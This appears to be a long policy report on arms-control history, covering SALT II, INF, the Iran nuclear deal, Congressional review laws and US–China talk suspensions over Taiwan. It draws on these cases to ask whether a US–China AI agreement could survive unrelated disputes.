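At the end of August 1979 Senator Frank Church announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade of two or three thousand men in Cuba. Church chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and supported SALT II, but he faced a hard re-election campaign in Idaho. He soon said the Senate would not approve the treaty unless the brigade left. Carter called the situation unacceptable. Officials then found that Soviet troops had been in Cuba since 1962, and on October 1 Carter settled for Soviet assurances and closer surveillance.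 The committee endorsed the treaty in November by only 9 votes to 6.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never took it up again. Carter still thought the treaty served American interests and did not withdraw it, but he probably could not have won a vote that winter.

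Part of the trouble was that SALT II took almost seven years to negotiate, long enough for several unrelated disputes to arise. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) explains that the nuclear relationship resisted sudden change, which made it stable in a crisis but also made talks slow and difficult.

Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's limits as long as the other did. President Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, yet in 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle an older missile submarine to stay within its limits. The Soviet Union complied less fully. It kept about the same number of launchers instead of cutting them to 2,250, and Washington accused it of testing a forbidden new missile. Reagan gave up the limits in 1986 in a dispute over weapons, citing Soviet violations of arms agreements.

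Governments might go on observing AI limits after a political breakdown, as they did with missile limits, but compliance would be harder to verify. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos without the other side's help, whereas inspectors would need permission to enter data centres, and a government angry about Taiwan could stop admitting them.

### Reagan's four subjects and the INF Treaty

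George Shultz, who became Reagan's secretary of state in July 1982, persuaded him to negotiate with Moscow on four subjects: arms control, regional conflicts such as Afghanistan, human rights, and bilateral matters such as consulates and cultural exchanges. American officials raised all four at senior meetings but did not require progress on one as a condition for progress on another. In a speech in October 1984, Shultz argued that rigid linkage would let Moscow set the pace of the relationship, since any Soviet misdeed would oblige Washington to stop work on agreements it wanted.

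The approach had an early test on September 1, 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. Reagan called it a massacre, but within days he sent his negotiators back to Geneva for talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators walked out that November because the first new American missiles had arrived in West Germany. Keeping other subjects out of the talks could not have prevented the walkout, since the dispute was about the weapons under negotiation.

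The talks resumed in 1985, and this time the Soviet Union held up agreement by linking two issues. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to conclude a treaty on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on his planned missile defence. The issues were related, because a country facing better defences may want more missiles. Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987, two weeks after Sakharov, whom he had recently released from internal exile, called for this at a forum in Moscow.

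Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

American officials pressed human rights demands throughout the talks. In April 1987, while in Moscow for arms talks, Shultz attended a Passover meal with refuseniks at the ambassador's residence. Two days before the signing, around 200,000 people marched in Washington for the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate. Reagan raised the subject with Gorbachev at the summit but would have signed the treaty whatever the answer. Jewish emigration had begun to recover that year, so Moscow could evidently make concessions on human rights without a formal treaty condition.

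When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for almost eight years. The invasion had stopped SALT II, but the Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. It helped that Gorbachev had begun to withdraw his troops by then, and that Moscow was giving up more missiles than Washington and had accepted inspectors on its bases. Conservatives also trusted Reagan more than they had trusted Carter. The Senate's most important condition concerned how later presidents could interpret the treaty. The United States left it in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned.

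### What the Iran deal left out

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to give up 98% of its enriched uranium. It also agreed to fill the core of a reactor with concrete and to admit inspectors to its whole nuclear supply chain, President Barack Obama said in *Remarks by the President on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (White House, 2015). In return, Iran got relief from economic sanctions imposed over its nuclear programme.

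The agreement did not require Iran to stop supporting armed groups such as Hezbollah, to recognise Israel, to improve human rights or to release the Americans in its prisons. Missiles were a partial exception, because the UN Security Council had included bans on arms and missile technology in its nuclear sanctions. Obama conceded at a press conference that, on a literal reading, these bans should have lapsed once a nuclear agreement was in place (White House, *Press Conference by the President*, 2015). His negotiators got the arms ban extended for five years and the missile ban for eight. The United States also kept its own sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights.

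Obama gave a separate reason for each exclusion. He said that if he had tied the talks to the release of the prisoners, Iran might have held on to them to try to get more concessions, and he would have found it harder to walk away. When NPR (2015) asked why Iran should not have to recognise Israel, he called the demand reasonable in itself but said that making it a condition would be like refusing to sign until the Iranian regime had completely transformed. He wanted the nuclear limits because he could not count on such a change.

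Another reason he gave was that China, India, Japan and other partners had cut their purchases of Iranian oil, at a cost of billions of dollars, because they agreed on one "very specific, narrow, but profound issue". He said they had never signed up to a campaign about Hezbollah or Israel. A US–China agreement on AI alone would not have to hold together a coalition of this kind, though Washington does depend on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

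American and Iranian diplomats negotiated over the prisoners separately. Iran freed four Americans on January 16, 2016, the day sanctions relief began, and Obama granted clemency to seven people held or charged in the United States. Washington also flew $400 million in cash to Iran as part of settling an old dispute over undelivered weapons. The State Department later admitted that it had held the money back until the prisoners left. Obama therefore kept the prisoners out of the nuclear agreement but used linkage elsewhere to free them.

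The next day the Treasury imposed sanctions on people and companies involved in Iran's missile programme. Iran complained but kept to the nuclear limits. In August 2017, after a 98–2 vote in the Senate, Congress added penalties over missiles, terrorism and human rights. Iran again stayed in the agreement. For more than two years the United States and Iran punished or denounced each other over issues the deal excluded, without ending it.

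### The review law

Obama did not submit the agreement as a treaty, because he could suspend most American sanctions with waivers Congress had already authorized. Members of both parties in Congress wanted a say, and in April 2015 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 19 to 0 for a bill to give them one, according to the Congressional Record.

The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it, with an assessment of whether the United States could verify compliance. Congress then had 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if it arrived between July 10 and September 7, and the president could not relax statutory sanctions during the review. Congress could pass a joint resolution approving or disapproving the agreement. If it passed neither, the president could go ahead.

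The Act also required the president to decide every 90 days whether he could certify that:

- Iran was fully carrying out the agreement and had not committed a material breach that it had failed to correct;
- it had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme;
- the suspension of sanctions was proportionate to Iran's nuclear measures and vital to American security.

If the president did not certify these things, Congress could vote quickly on restoring the sanctions. The certification did not cover terrorism, missiles or human rights, but he had to report on them every six months. A non-binding passage said the government should deal promptly with matters the agreement left out, including detained Americans.

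An earlier draft required the president to certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans, but the committee removed the clause to avoid a veto. Senator John Barrasso tried to restore it on April 29, and the Senate rejected his amendment 54 to 45, according to Reuters' *Senate Kills Iran ‘Poison Pill’ Amendment*.

Senator Marco Rubio, who was running for president, proposed to block any deal unless Iran's leaders accepted Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat and a strong supporter of Israel, prevented an immediate vote. "Yes, it's a poison pill. Yes, it will defeat this bill," he said, according to East Idaho News' *Senator Risch* (2015). Senate Democrats' *Rubio request to call up amendments* records that Cardin also objected to Rubio's amendments on detained Americans and additional certifications. Rubio accused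 colleagues of avoiding a difficult vote, and his critics said he was building a foreign policy reputation for his campaign.

Latin Times' *Senate Passes Iran Bill After Marco Rubio Amendment Removed* reports that Republican leaders too blocked votes on such amendments, because they wanted a law that could survive a veto. The Senate passed the bill 98–1 on May 7. Rubio voted for it even though it lacked his condition. The one vote against came from Senator Tom Cotton, who had wanted to demand much deeper nuclear cuts.

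### The votes of September 2015

Republicans controlled both houses when the completed Iran agreement reached Congress. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving it. In the Senate, the resolution of disapproval needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a final vote.

After the resolution failed twice, Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, proposed an amendment barring sanctions relief until Iran recognised Israel and released the detained Americans. The Senate Republican Leader's *McConnell Amendment Would Link Lifting Sanctions to Iran’s Recognition of Israel* (2015) calls these conditions "two simple benchmarks". His party had kept much the same conditions out of the bill in the spring. Allowing such a vote in May would have risked losing the review law, but by September he had little to lose. According to CNN's *Senate Republicans’ Last Gasp On Iran Nuclear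 Deal Fails*, the amendment was designed to make Democrats choose between the agreement and their commitment to Israel and the detained Americans.

The September tallies in this table come from Human Rights Voices' *S.Amdt. 2640, Senate refuses to permit up/down vote on Iran deal* (2015), Morning Consult's *McConnell Moves Next Iran Votes to Thursday* (2015) and The Washington Times (2015).

| Date in 2015 | Proposal in the Senate | For | Against | Result |
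|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Require a certification on terrorism | 45 | 54 | Rejected |
| May 7 | Pass the review law | 98 | 1 | Passed |
| September 10 | End debate on disapproval | 58 | 42 | Two votes short |
| September 15 | End debate on disapproval | 56 | 42 | Four votes short |
| September 17 | End debate on the Israel and prisoner conditions | 53 | 45 | Seven votes short |
| September 17 | End debate on disapproval | 56 | 42 | Four votes short |

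Several opponents of the agreement also opposed McConnell's amendment. Their debate is in the Congressional Record under *Hire More Heroes Act of 2015* (2015), the title of the unrelated bill McConnell was amending. Senator Robert Menendez, a Democrat who thought the deal was bad, pointed out that the amendment would let it proceed if Iran met the two demands. If the deal was as good for Iran as its critics claimed, he said, Iran might agree to them. Cardin, who had also come out against the deal, did not trust any Iranian statement about Israel. Jeff Flake, a Republican opponent, said he would vote to end debate but then vote against the amendment, because the whole agreement should not depend on those two items.

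It is fairly clear that McConnell did not expect Iran to accept his amendment's demands that it recognize Israel and release the prisoners. He objected to the nuclear terms, which meeting those demands would not have changed. The amendment's defeat also shows the weakness of the tactic, because setting a condition implies that the agreement becomes acceptable once the other side meets it.

The review law's voting rule protected the deal more than the arguments did. Obama needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, and because he had 42, he never had to use one. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in favour, but 58 senators had voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. If Congress reviewed an AI agreement under the same rule, a president could keep it with the support of little more than a third of one chamber.

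### The American withdrawal

The deal was easier to approve because it was not a treaty, but that also made it easier to leave. During the September debate, Senator David Perdue called it a non-binding political agreement that the next president could abandon. That April, NPR had asked Obama about a Republican candidate's promise to revoke it on his first day in office. Obama replied that most American agreements were not formal treaties, and that he was confident any president would know enough about foreign policy to respect them.

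Trump took office in January 2017. International inspectors kept reporting that Iran was within the nuclear limits, and he certified its compliance twice. In October he refused to certify again, saying the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. The review law gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions through a fast-track procedure, but the Republican majority did not use it. Trump withdrew from the deal on May 8, 2018.

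Trump's speech, in the White House's *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), drew heavily on what Obama had left out. He complained that the deal placed "no limits at all" on Iran's other conduct, including its activities in Syria and Yemen, and failed to deal with its ballistic missiles. He said Iran had used money from sanctions relief to build missiles and support terrorism. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump is Ending United States Participation* also said the deal had enabled Iran's "malign behavior".

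But Trump also objected to the deal's nuclear terms. Some limits would expire, inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and he argued that even full compliance would leave Iran close to a bomb. In January 2018 he set out four terms for staying in the deal. Three concerned inspections or the nuclear limits, and the fourth concerned long-range missiles. He did not ask Iran to recognize Israel. Because a nuclear warhead needs a means of delivery, critics could call the deal incomplete even as a nuclear agreement. An AI agreement that limited training but ignored chips would be open to the same criticism.

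US demands grew after the withdrawal. The Center for Israel Education describes eight elements that the White House wanted in any replacement agreement, including that Iran give up intercontinental and nuclear-capable missiles, stop supporting Hezbollah and Hamas, and stop calling for Israel's destruction. The Center considers some of the eight realistic and others only aspirational.

It is hard to say whether including these subjects in 2015 would have kept Trump in the deal. He had campaigned against it as one of Obama's failures. Leaving them out gave him good arguments, particularly with people who saw Iran receive money while its allies fought in Syria, but he had other reasons to leave.

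### Was a broader deal possible?

Obama argued that the "better deal" his critics wanted was not available. He was mostly answering people who wanted Iran to dismantle its whole nuclear programme, but part of his argument also applies to a deal covering other issues. He said other countries had joined the sanctions to stop an Iranian bomb and would not enforce them for another five, ten or fifteen years just because Congress had set new aims. He also compared the agreement to those Washington had made with the Soviet Union while Moscow was arming America's enemies.

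Iran's leaders gave little sign that they would bargain over the subjects the deal excluded. In 2014, during the nuclear talks, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei publicly ridiculed the idea of limiting missiles. Jewish Virtual Library's *Trump Withdraws from the Iran Nuclear Deal* reports that in May 2018 Khamenei demanded that European governments promise not to seek negotiations on missiles or Iran's regional activities. Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for about a year after Trump left the deal, then began to exceed them. Trump's renewed sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy, but he had not reached a broader agreement when his first term ended in January 2021.

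There is some evidence on the other side. In 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran sent Washington a paper offering talks on Iran's nuclear programme, its support for armed groups and its attitude to Israel. The Bush administration did not pursue the offer, and people who handled the paper disagree about whether Iran's leaders had approved it. American troops had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighbouring Iraq, so Iran's leaders may have felt more vulnerable then than in 2015.

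More recent events have not settled the question. CNN (2026) reported a preliminary agreement between the United States and Iran, and MEAWW's *Senate rejects Iran war powers measure amid questions over secret deal* noted that the 2015 review law applies to any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The text was still secret when MEAWW published the article. If it covers missiles or armed groups, negotiators will have achieved this only after a war, a much greater sacrifice than Obama's critics proposed in 2015.

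### The cases compared

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, because of Western support for Ukraine. It refused inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. China similarly halted arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024.

The table shows where each agreement stayed separate from other disputes. Governments signed all five, so the table can't be used to estimate how often an unrelated dispute prevents an agreement.

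| Agreement | Separated in the talks? | Separated at home? | Separated in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Yes. The two sides argued about Vietnam and missiles in different meetings | Yes. Jackson's demand concerned missile numbers | Yes. Moscow went ahead despite the mining of Haiphong |
| SALT II (1979) | Yes. Carter criticised Soviet repression but set no human rights condition | No. Senators brought in Soviet actions in Africa and Cuba | Partly. Carter shelved the treaty over Afghanistan, but both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986 |
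| INF Treaty (1987) | Yes. Human rights and Afghanistan were parallel subjects | Yes. The Senate's main condition concerned interpretation | Yes. Reagan continued talks after the airliner attack and signed during the Afghan war |
| Iran deal (2015) | Mostly. UN limits on arms and missiles continued for some years | Yes, narrowly. Conditions on terrorism, Israel and prisoners failed | Until 2018. Trump then cited the excluded subjects along with nuclear faults |
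| New START (2010) | Yes. The text covered only nuclear forces | Mostly. Senators' main demand was money for American nuclear weapons | Partly. Russia stopped inspections over Ukraine but promised to keep the limits |

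## New laws on Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and Beijing's suspension of talks, 2019–2024

After Congress gave up its yearly vote on China's tariffs, it no longer had a regular occasion to attach human rights demands to trade. Starting in 2019, it passed laws that punish particular conduct in Hong Kong and Xinjiang, regardless of what else the two governments are negotiating. Beijing's main tool in the same years was suspending talks that Washington wanted.

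### The Hong Kong Act and the Phase One trade deal

After Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, American law treated the city more favourably than the mainland, with lower tariffs and looser export controls, on the understanding that it largely governed itself. In 2019, after months of protests set off by a bill to allow extradition to the mainland, Congress required a yearly review of whether Hong Kong was still autonomous enough to justify this treatment.

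The *Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act of 2019*, as printed in the Congressional Record (2019), requires the secretary of state to certify at least once a year whether Hong Kong still deserves separate treatment. A negative finding does not itself end that treatment, but the president can end it by executive order. The president must also list people responsible for torture, arbitrary detention or forced removal to the mainland, freeze their American assets and bar them from the country. The act limits these sanctions to five years and lets the president waive them for anyone if he certifies that this is in the national interest. The Commerce Department must report on whether American technology passes through Hong Kong into Chinese systems for mass surveillance and predictive policing.

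Representative Chris Smith, who first introduced the Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act in 2014, said that diplomats, committee chairs and American businesses in Hong Kong had opposed it every time. In the House debate, he regretted Clinton's 1994 decision and argued that China would respect the rule of law more if Washington had tied human rights to MFN status "and stuck to it". The Senate passed the bill unanimously on November 19, 2019, and the House passed it 417 to 1 the next day, according to Radio Free Asia's *Hong Kong Human Rights And Democracy Act Passes US House*.

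Trump was then close to a "Phase One" trade deal, a truce in the tariff war he had begun in 2018. He had acknowledged that Hong Kong could complicate the negotiations, according to WVTF's *Trump signs bill in support of pro democracy demonstrators in Hong Kong* (2019). But Congress had more than enough votes to override a veto, and he signed the bill on November 27. He said he did so "out of respect for President Xi, China, and the people of Hong Kong" (Fortune, 2019).

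Beijing summoned the American ambassador, and a vice foreign minister, Le Yucheng, warned him that such actions could affect "cooperation in important areas", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Hong Kong Bill Backing Protesters, Angering China*. China's actual retaliation was much narrower. It barred American naval ships from visiting Hong Kong and announced sanctions on five American non-governmental organisations, according to The China Project's *Trump signs bill supporting Hong Kong protesters*.

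The Act did not slow the trade talks for long, if at all. On December 13, sixteen days after Trump signed the Act, the two governments announced that they had agreed on terms, and they signed the deal on January 15, 2020. Observers had expected this because both leaders wanted an agreement, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hands tied by Hong Kong democracy act, Donald Trump sends signal*. Trump needed good news for farmers before an election, and Xi faced China's slowest growth in nearly thirty years. Beijing may also have made allowances for Trump because he plainly had not asked for the law.

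The Act had its main effect after Beijing imposed its national security law in mid-2020, when Trump ended most of Hong Kong's separate treatment. The Phase One deal had no provision preventing this.

### The ban on goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117-78* (2021), requires American customs officers to presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list, and to keep it out. An importer can overcome the presumption only by answering all the customs officers' questions and producing "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods were not made with forced labour. The law gives priority to cotton, tomatoes and polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels.

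The House passed an earlier version by 428 to 1 on December 8, 2021. It passed the final text by voice vote on December 14, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent two days later. Biden signed it on December 23, and the import ban took effect in June 2022.

The ban will expire after eight years, or sooner if the president determines that Beijing has ended mass internment, forced labour and other gross abuses in Xinjiang. This makes it a condition on selling Xinjiang's goods in the United States, but neither it nor the Hong Kong Act is a condition on any agreement with Beijing. An AI agreement could begin or end without affecting either law. The laws could still matter in the bargaining, because a president could not offer Xi an early end to the import ban without making that determination or persuading Congress to change the law.

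### Kerry's attempt to keep climate separate

The Biden administration wanted above all to keep climate separate from its other disputes with China, but solar panels linked climate to Xinjiang. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, called climate a "critical standalone issue". In January 2021 he promised that American differences with China "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate", Time reported. He said this partly to reassure Americans who feared that Biden would keep quiet about Xinjiang in return for lower Chinese emissions.

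Beijing immediately rejected Kerry's attempt to set aside confrontation and cooperate on climate change. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change*, said that cooperation on particular subjects could not survive wider tensions, unlike "flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". From Beijing's point of view, Kerry was asking China to help with an American priority while Washington kept imposing sanctions and restricting Chinese technology.

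At first the disagreement made little practical difference. Kerry visited Shanghai in April 2021 and issued a joint statement with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. In July his adviser Jonathan Pershing told members of Congress that the climate talks had so far avoided sensitive subjects such as forced labour in the solar industry. He said climate and human rights were things "we can separate out", according to CNN's *The US and China can't get along* (2021).

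Kerry went to Tianjin at the end of August for more talks. This time Foreign Minister Wang Yi also spoke to him, by video on September 1. Wang said that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021) also records that he told Washington to respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom lines" that Chinese officials had presented in July. The lists contained American actions that Beijing wanted reversed, such as visa restrictions and the attempt to extradite Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive. The bottom lines were that Washington must not challenge China's political system, obstruct its development or infringe its sovereignty.

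Wang made his demand alongside the climate talks and attached a warning, but he did not say that China would stop the talks if Washington ignored the lists. Kerry left Tianjin without a joint statement. Li Shuo, a Greenpeace adviser in China, told CNN that Beijing objected to the United States doing too little about its own emissions and then blaming China. Kerry was also pressing China to give up coal, which it would have found hard whatever the political conditions.

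On November 10, 2021, the two countries issued a joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, promising to work together on methane and other emissions. By then American prosecutors had let Meng go home, which met one of the demands on Beijing's lists. The United States had met few of Wang's other demands, but the cooperation continued for another nine months.

### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

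Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, landed in Taipei on August 2, 2022. She was the most senior American politician to visit since Newt Gingrich, an earlier Speaker, in 1997. The White House had tried hard to stop her, according to a Carnegie Endowment study (2026) of Biden's China policy that draws on interviews with 33 of his former officials. Senior officials briefed her on intelligence that China would react furiously, and asked Taiwan to withdraw its invitation. Pelosi told them that only a call from Biden would make a difference. He did not call, partly because he believed in the separation of powers and partly because he feared looking weak on China.

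Beijing did not accept that Biden could not control House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. She belonged to his party and flew to Taiwan on a government aircraft, which he could in theory have withheld. After her visit, China fired missiles over Taiwan and, on August 5, announced eight measures against the United States. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) describes China as "canceling" three kinds of military talks but only "suspending" the other five kinds of cooperation.

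*The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Shattuck, 2026) gives the dates when commanders and defence policy officials resumed contact. The table adds what is publicly known about the other suspended talks.

| Channel | First known contact after the closure | Time closed | What accompanied the reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls between theater commanders, who run forces in a region | September 2024 | 25 months | Biden–Xi summit in California, November 2023 |
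| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | January 2024 | 17 months | The same summit |
| Meetings on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air | April 2024 | 20 months | The same summit |
| Return of illegal immigrants to China | By June 2024, when a US charter flight carried 116 people | 22 months at most | No known concession |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | No clear public date | Unknown | Unknown |
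| Work against transnational crime | No clear public date | Unknown | Unknown |
| Work against illegal drugs | January 2024 | 17 months | The summit, and the end of US trade restrictions on a Chinese police institute |
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months | Biden–Xi meeting in Bali |

The climate talks, the subject of Wang's warning, were the quickest to recover. Biden and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Bali on November 14, 2022. The meeting itself was valuable to Xi. American officials thought he wanted to appear as Biden's equal before a Chinese public tired of Covid lockdowns and a weak economy, and they spent many hours arranging the photographs. A year later, Kerry and Xie negotiated for four days at the Sunnylands estate in California, where China agreed to cover all greenhouse gases in its next national targets. But the Carnegie Endowment judged the overall effect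 of the climate diplomacy quite modest.

Washington made a more definite concession on drugs, lifting a penalty it had imposed over human rights abuses to get Chinese help against fentanyl. The opioid, often made with Chinese chemicals, was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. In 2020 the Commerce Department had restricted exports to a forensic institute of China's police ministry because of abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing complained that this made cooperation on drugs harder. The department lifted the restriction on November 16, 2023, the day after Biden and Xi agreed in California to resume that cooperation.

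The military talks took longest to resume. Many of these contacts had already lapsed during the pandemic, so Beijing gave up less by suspending them in 2022 than it appeared to. Beijing had never shared the American view of the talks. Chinese officials told their counterparts that better crisis communication would encourage the United States to take more risks near China, and that American forces could best prevent an accident by leaving the region. In 2023 Defense Minister Li Shangfu also refused to meet the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, because Li was under US sanctions. Biden kept the sanctions. Xi dismissed Li in October for other reasons, and Li's successor met Austin the following May.

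The United States sold Taiwan over $5 billion of weapons during Biden's term, although Beijing has always demanded an end to arms sales, and in December 2022 Congress authorised military financing for the island. But American officials may have become more careful because of the suspensions. They persuaded the next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, to meet Taiwan's president in California in 2023 instead of flying to Taipei.

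A second freeze began during the first. In early February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, and Washington postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. After an American fighter shot the balloon down, Beijing cut off contact with the US ambassador, Nicholas Burns, for about three months, until the Chinese foreign minister invited him to lunch. Burns told the Carnegie Endowment that "China turns access on and off as punishment or reward", and that his predecessors had experienced the same.

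### Arms control in 2024

American and Chinese officials held a rare round of talks on nuclear arms control on November 6, 2023. Washington proposed another round, but on July 17, 2024, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said China had decided to "hold off" because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. He said China was willing to continue if Washington respected its "core interests" and created the "necessary conditions". Unlike Wang's warning about the oasis, Lin's statement made talks on one subject depend on American conduct on another.

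*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four proposed sales to Taiwan that the Biden administration had approved since the November round. They covered military electronics, aircraft parts and attack drones, and were worth just over $1 billion in total. Congress had also provided $2 billion in April 2024 to finance Taiwan's purchases of American arms.

The State Department replied that Beijing had chosen to "follow Russia's lead", since Moscow had stopped New START inspections because of Ukraine. Biden's policy was "compartmentalization", or handling nuclear risks separately from other disputes, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

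Taiwan may not have been Beijing's only reason for suspending the talks, or even its main one. China had several hundred nuclear warheads and was building more, while the United States had several thousand. Chinese officials had long argued that Washington and Moscow should reduce their arsenals first. They had little to gain from talks in which Americans would ask about China's build-up. The arms sales to Taiwan let them blame Washington for the suspension.

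Other talks continued despite the same arms sales. American and Chinese defence officials held policy talks in September 2024, and the theatre commanders had their first call since 2022. If Taiwan had been the only reason for the suspension, Beijing would probably have stopped these military contacts too, as it did in 2022.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed at their California summit in November 2023 that officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation included White House and State Department officials and technical specialists. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting partly as a conversation about the whole US–China relationship.

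Beijing said publicly that it had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Four participants likewise told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates were interested in export controls. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in this format while Biden was president.

Beijing attended the Geneva meeting despite the export controls and the dispute over Taiwan, even though Congress had passed the $2 billion in military financing only three weeks before. But the controls gave the Chinese delegates a reason to show little interest in American safety proposals. Beijing never formally suspended the dialogue, so nobody can say whether the talks stopped because of the chip controls, because both sides found the first meeting unproductive, or because an American election was approaching.

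On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Xi named Taiwan first among four "red lines" for the United States, but he did not make the nuclear statement conditional on progress on Taiwan. The arms control talks were still on hold, and no new round took place before Biden left office.

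The two leaders could agree on this partly because it required little of them. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep people involved in nuclear launch decisions, and there was no sign that China intended to let a machine decide. The statement did not require inspections, data exchanges or further meetings. In arms control talks, Chinese officials would have faced questions about the size and purpose of their arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment calls the Lima agreement a "modest victory for strategic stability".

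### Which subjects Beijing suspends

The Hong Kong and Xinjiang laws hurt Chinese interests more directly than Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which lasted less than a day. Yet Beijing answered the Hong Kong law with symbolic penalties, and it continued climate talks when the ban on Xinjiang goods took effect in June 2022. It suspended those talks six weeks later over Taiwan. Other disputes can also freeze talks, as the balloon incident did, but both formal suspensions were over Taiwan.

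Beijing seems to choose what to suspend by how much Washington wants it. Shattuck argues that Chinese leaders expected the 2022 suspensions to hurt the United States more than China. They kept cooperating where they wanted something themselves, which supports his argument. On August 26, 2022, three weeks after the countermeasures, Beijing signed an agreement to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies. Without it, around 200 of those companies risked losing their listings on American stock exchanges. The Phase One deal likewise survived the Hong Kong Act because Xi wanted the deal.

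The closures with known dates lasted between three months and just over two years. Most reopenings followed a meeting between Biden and Xi, so the length of a closure depended heavily on when both leaders next wanted a summit.

Leaders' statements lasted longer than working talks, but the comparison overstates their durability. Beijing can cancel a meeting of experts by not attending, whereas to withdraw the Lima statement it would have to announce that it might let AI launch nuclear weapons, which would alarm other countries and gain it nothing. Practical promises made at summits were more fragile. In Bali, Biden and Xi agreed that Blinken would visit China, but within three months he had postponed the trip because of the balloon.

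A shared rule on the use of AI, one form of size (b), could probably survive a dispute over Taiwan if it needed no meetings or inspections, though nobody would be checking compliance. An incident channel looks more vulnerable to suspension because it resembles the military contacts that Beijing closed for longest. Shattuck thinks AI talks are at "immense risk" of suspension if an American politician acts in support of Taiwan. He wrote in August 2026, before Trump and Xi set up their dialogue, and assumed that AI talks were mainly an American priority. If Beijing wants the channel for its own safety, it has less reason to close it.

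Even an open channel is of little use if officials do not answer it during a crisis. When Austin and General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, tried to speak to their Chinese counterparts about the balloon, the Chinese side declined because "the atmosphere wasn't conducive".

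## Taiwan arms, trade talks and the AI dialogue at the summits of 2025 and 2026

Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. Each had shown in the preceding months that he could damage the other's economy. Trump halved the tariff he had imposed over fentanyl and postponed a rule extending export controls to many more Chinese firms. Xi suspended new controls on rare earths for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. Trump told reporters afterwards that Taiwan had not come up.

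According to China, Xi named AI at Busan as one of several subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, but the leaders did not set up talks on it. American and Chinese experts were holding a private dialogue on the digital economy that week. In a joint paper published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), they describe AI as a source of "systemic risks that no single country can address alone".

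In December 2025 Trump approved a record $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan. In response, Beijing sanctioned American defence companies and held large military exercises around the island, but it kept to the trade truce. Five months later Xi received Trump in Beijing.

### The $14 billion package

By March 2026 a larger package was ready for Trump's approval. It consisted mostly of PAC-3 and NASAMS missiles, which shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles, according to a Reuters report carried as Newsmax's *Sources* (2026). One source told Reuters that "everything is done" except for the president's decision. Another $6 billion of weapons was waiting to follow. Taiwan wants a Patriot missile system, new radar and an automated command system for an air defence network it calls T-Dome, according to UA.News' *President Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*, citing The Japan Times.

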